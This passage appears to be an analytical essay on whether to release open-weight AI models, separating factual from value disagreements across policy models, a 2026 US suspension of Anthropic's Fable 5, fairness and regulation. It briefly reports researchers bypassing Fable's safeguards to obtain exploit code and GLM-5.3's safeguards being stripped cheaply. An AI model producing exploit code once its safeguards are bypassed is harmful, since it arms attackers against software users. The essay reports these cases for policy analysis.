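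*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives an idea of how much such judgments matter. It models four policies under 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for selected defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and release with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, because Commey chose the input ranges. But controlled access came out best in 31.5% of the combinations with a low weight on the benefits of openness, and in 6.5% of those with a high weight. Those benefits include privacy, competition and local control, which people value differently. The severity of a catastrophe is also an input, so someone has to decide how bad one would be before running the model.

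### Who has to prove their case

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce more cheaply. It points out that people wouldn't accept restrictions on speech, groceries or electricity without compelling evidence of harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which contains the nonproliferation plan that Toner criticises, puts the burden of proof on the developer because nobody can undo a release. It calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation of any model that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and says it is irresponsible to release one that can.

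The burden of proof matters because information is imperfect, and people can usually agree on a range at most. If both sides accept that a release adds between 0.02% and 1% to the chance of an attack, one can argue that this is too uncertain to justify restricting the release, while the other can argue the same about allowing it.

Part of the argument for precaution is factual, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release gains 10 points if the model is harmless and loses 50 if it is dangerous. A six-month test would show which it is, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a fifth. If the chance of danger is 10%, releasing now is worth 4 points on average and waiting is worth 7.2. If the chance is 1%, releasing now is worth 9.4 and waiting 7.9. Waiting is better only if the chance of danger exceeds about 4% and the test can distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one.

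Waiting to release weights can also do lasting damage. AI Frontiers warns that businesses and public agencies could come to depend on a few companies and might find it hard to leave later. Leaving would still be possible, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

The commentary also claimed in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". A year later, GLM-5.3 could build working browser exploits. Someone who accepts the commentary's standard of proof could reasonably conclude that the evidence on hacking now meets it. AI Frontiers also accepted that governments could require outside evaluation before release if necessary, which is close to what Amodei wants. The two positions would still differ on what to do when an evaluation was inconclusive.

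### Small chances of enormous harm

Suppose a release adds a 0.2% chance of an attack that kills a million people and is certain to save 3,000 lives by speeding up medical research. The expected number of deaths is 2,000, so the release saves 1,000 lives on average, but many people would still refuse to release the model.

Some of them may think the figure of a million is too low, because an attack on that scale would overwhelm hospitals and governments and cause further deaths. If the true toll were two million, the expected number of deaths would be 4,000, and someone who only counts lives would refuse too. That is a disagreement about facts. Others would refuse even after counting every death, because they don't think anyone should gamble with a disaster of that size, and no trial could show that they are wrong.

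People also disagree about how much weight to give an uncertain risk. A release that definitely adds 0.2% has the same average effect as one that is equally likely to add nothing or 0.4%. AI Frontiers would give the second risk less weight, because it argues that confidence in an estimate should count alongside probability and damage, but a more cautious person would give it more, because the true figure might be twice the average.

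*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions a poll in which AI experts were split over banning future open models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". The wording doesn't specify how much the models would help. A pollster could find out what divides the experts by giving them all the same estimates of how much and asking again. If they were still split, the cause would be their values.

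### Spreading power

The signatories of the July letter want open weights partly to keep a few companies from controlling AI. Whether open weights prevent this is a question of fact. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised processors. At $25,000 each, the price quoted above for the processors that ran Llama 3.1, 64 would cost $1.6 million. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a developer who publishes weights but keeps the data secret, and trains on computers only it can afford, has shared a product but not the ability to make one. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says open weights are likely to increase competition among companies that build applications, but describes their effect on competition among companies that train the models as uncertain.

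Hardware costs also limit misuse. Tse and colleagues expect them to confine misuse of the largest open-weight models mainly to well-resourced attackers. Supporters of release therefore can't easily argue both that hardware costs keep criminals out and that releasing the weights empowers everyone. Hosting partly resolves this conflict, because a small clinic can pay a company to run the model, while a criminal who wants secrecy can't. The clinic gets lower prices and a choice of suppliers, but not full control.

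Open weights may also shift power to someone else instead of spreading it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes Chinese open-weight models as a state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Customers could keep the versions they had already downloaded but might lose access to better ones.

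People who agreed on how far a release would spread power could still disagree about how much risk that was worth. Someone who sees a dominant AI company as an expensive nuisance would accept very little risk to prevent one, but someone who sees it as a threat to self-government would accept more. Amodei also fears concentrated power, but he worries most about authoritarian states. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told Axios that the US administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). These fears rest partly on predictions about who would abuse power, and history offers some evidence about that, but not enough to settle the disagreement.

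### When the US government switched off two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected security partners. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either one, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

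Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

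A company with its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept it after the shutdown. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the order as proof that American models were unreliable. Its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, said in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would now be more likely to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

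Researchers could estimate how often such shutdowns happen and what they cost. This one lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. A customer worried only about interruptions could keep a weaker open-weight model as a backup, so developers wouldn't have to publish their best models to address this concern. But some governments object to needing another country's permission, however rarely that country refuses it. They might accept a higher risk of attacks to avoid needing permission.

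The order also divides people who agree about what happened. Someone who wants governments to be able to stop a dangerous model can see it as evidence that closed models are safer, because the government could switch them off within hours. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, about an executive order issued ten days earlier, objects to regulation that relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

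The dispute over Fable's safeguards depends on values as well as technical facts. After the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Engineers can measure both rates, but those measurements don't settle how many honest users it is right to obstruct in order to stop one attacker.

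### Who is harmed and who benefits

A release can do more good than harm in total and still be unfair. Suppose it saves businesses around the world $1 billion and costs a few hospitals $100 million in ransomware attacks. Someone who adds up gains and losses would approve, but others might object that the hospitals never agreed to the risk and get little in return.

The House committee describes attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports it cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case doesn't show whether open weights mattered, because such a tool can also use a DeepSeek model through a hosted service. But if they did, the release harmed Korean banks and their customers while mostly benefiting other people. Women have similarly borne most of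 the harm from deepfake models.

Compensation could make some releases fairer, but it can't help people who die in a pandemic. It is also unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

Withholding a model also harms people, and some disputes about fairness are really about who those people are. Commey points out that a spy agency may be able to steal a withheld model or get an equivalent elsewhere, while a small hospital can't. In the starting case of Commey's model, which uses illustrative numbers, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and ordinary defenders take 1.43. If those figures were right, withholding would delay ordinary defenders more than sophisticated attackers. But unskilled attackers may have no substitute, in which case release would help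 them the most. Researchers could measure all three delays, and some people who now argue about fairness might then agree.

### Claims from people with money at stake

Companies have financial reasons to release too much as well as too little. Commey notes that a company selling a closed model keeps the revenue whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer. A company that publishes weights may attract developers and undercut a rival's product, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may oppose a ban partly because it doesn't want the government deciding which models companies can offer.

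Outsiders can check some of these companies' claims. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the June order was unnecessary, but anyone who can see the Amazon report can give Kimi K2.7 the same code and see whether it finds the same flaws. If it does, Anthropic was right on that point, whatever its motives. A company's motives also can't settle a question of values. Nvidia would profit from more competition among AI developers, but that competition might still be worth some added risk. Artzi, who is scathing about self-interest on all sides, still thinks the safety arguments for closed models have some force, because keeping a pistol in a cabinet with an imperfect lock is better than leaving it on the table.

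### What each policy has to assume

| Policy | Facts it depends on | Values it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Tests can predict harm quickly enough to be useful | Some delay is worth the added safety |
| Staged release | Defenders act before attackers find an equivalent | Some people may have a capability before others |
| Chip controls | Chinese developers can't easily replace the chips | Slowing China is worth lost trade and friction with other countries |
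| Banning Chinese models | Much of the danger comes from use by law-abiding companies | Security matters more than price and choice |
| Lighter EU duties for open models | Regulators can identify the dangerous ones | Openness deserves some special treatment |

Testing before release has the widest support. Z.ai helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, under which open-weight models should trigger safety measures at lower levels of capability than closed ones. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objects that a testing agency would be a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In Fortune (2026), he predicts long waits that would handicap American companies because China would not adopt the same rules. His objection is mostly factual, and would be answered if testing were fast or China agreed to the same rules.

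The current US framework reviews closed models before release but excludes open ones, according to Axios. This is odd if the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, because only closed models can be withdrawn. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

For staged release, Commey gives a formula for the chance that a typical selected defender is protected before attackers find an equivalent or the public release takes place:

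μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find an equivalent, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative rates of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 a year, a two-week head start like the one before GLM-5.3's release works 9% of the time, and a five-month head start works 55% of the time. Someone who supports a short head start therefore has to believe that defenders can act much faster than Commey's illustrative rate.

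The November rule on chip exports applies to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A person in one of those countries could resent the rule even if they accepted every estimate of its effect on China.

The US government has repeatedly considered acting against Chinese models and then held back. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials approved adding DeepSeek to a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. According to The Decoder, senior officials in July discussed sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers, then backed off after protests from Silicon Valley. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight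 Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developers over distillation.

A ban on Chinese models makes more sense as protection against dependence on China than as a way to stop criminals. The House committee compares the models to cheap Huawei network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. But Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) warns that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic, so reducing dependence on China could increase dependence on those two companies.

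The EU AI Act exempts some open models from certain duties if the developer publishes the weights and doesn't charge for the model. Models with "systemic risk" don't qualify, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers of these models, open or closed, must notify the Commission and take steps to make them safe. This compromise works only if regulators can tell which models pose systemic risk.

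The Act also has a gap for altered models. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that someone who modifies a model may take on a developer's duties, particularly if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safeguards for about $4,400, almost certainly using far less computing power than that. The people who do most to make a model dangerous may therefore have no duties under this test.

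### What people with different values could accept

People who disagree about release could still support some of the same measures. A government could pay open-source maintainers to repair flaws and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Both would reduce the damage from attacks, whether the attacker uses an open model, a closed model or no AI. Hospitals and power companies could keep a tested open-weight model on their own machines for emergencies, as Commey suggests. This would also work with a model whose weights aren't public, so even someone who opposes open release could support it.

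Governments could also pay for safer open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. The plan would appeal to people who want more competition and to people who want fewer dangerous models, provided that developers can make safeguards that last. Nobody has yet demonstrated such safeguards on a large model, but taxpayers would owe nothing if developers failed. Someone who thinks any very capable open model is too dangerous would still object.

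Many people could also accept rules that become stricter as models become more capable. Özcan and colleagues and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) both propose such rules. MAIAM would allow open weights in its two lower tiers but not in the top one. Supporters of release could accept such a system if the top tier contained very few models, and supporters of precaution if it contained every seriously dangerous one. They would have to agree on where the top tier begins, which depends on how much risk each side will tolerate.

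They could have that argument more honestly by stating their standards before the test results come in. A developer, a regulator and a critic could agree on one set of tests, and each could write down which results would lead them to support or oppose release. If the results then met the critic's standard for release, the critic would have to support it or admit to having some other objection. A developer whose model failed the developer's own standard would likewise have to oppose release or admit to having some other reason for supporting it.
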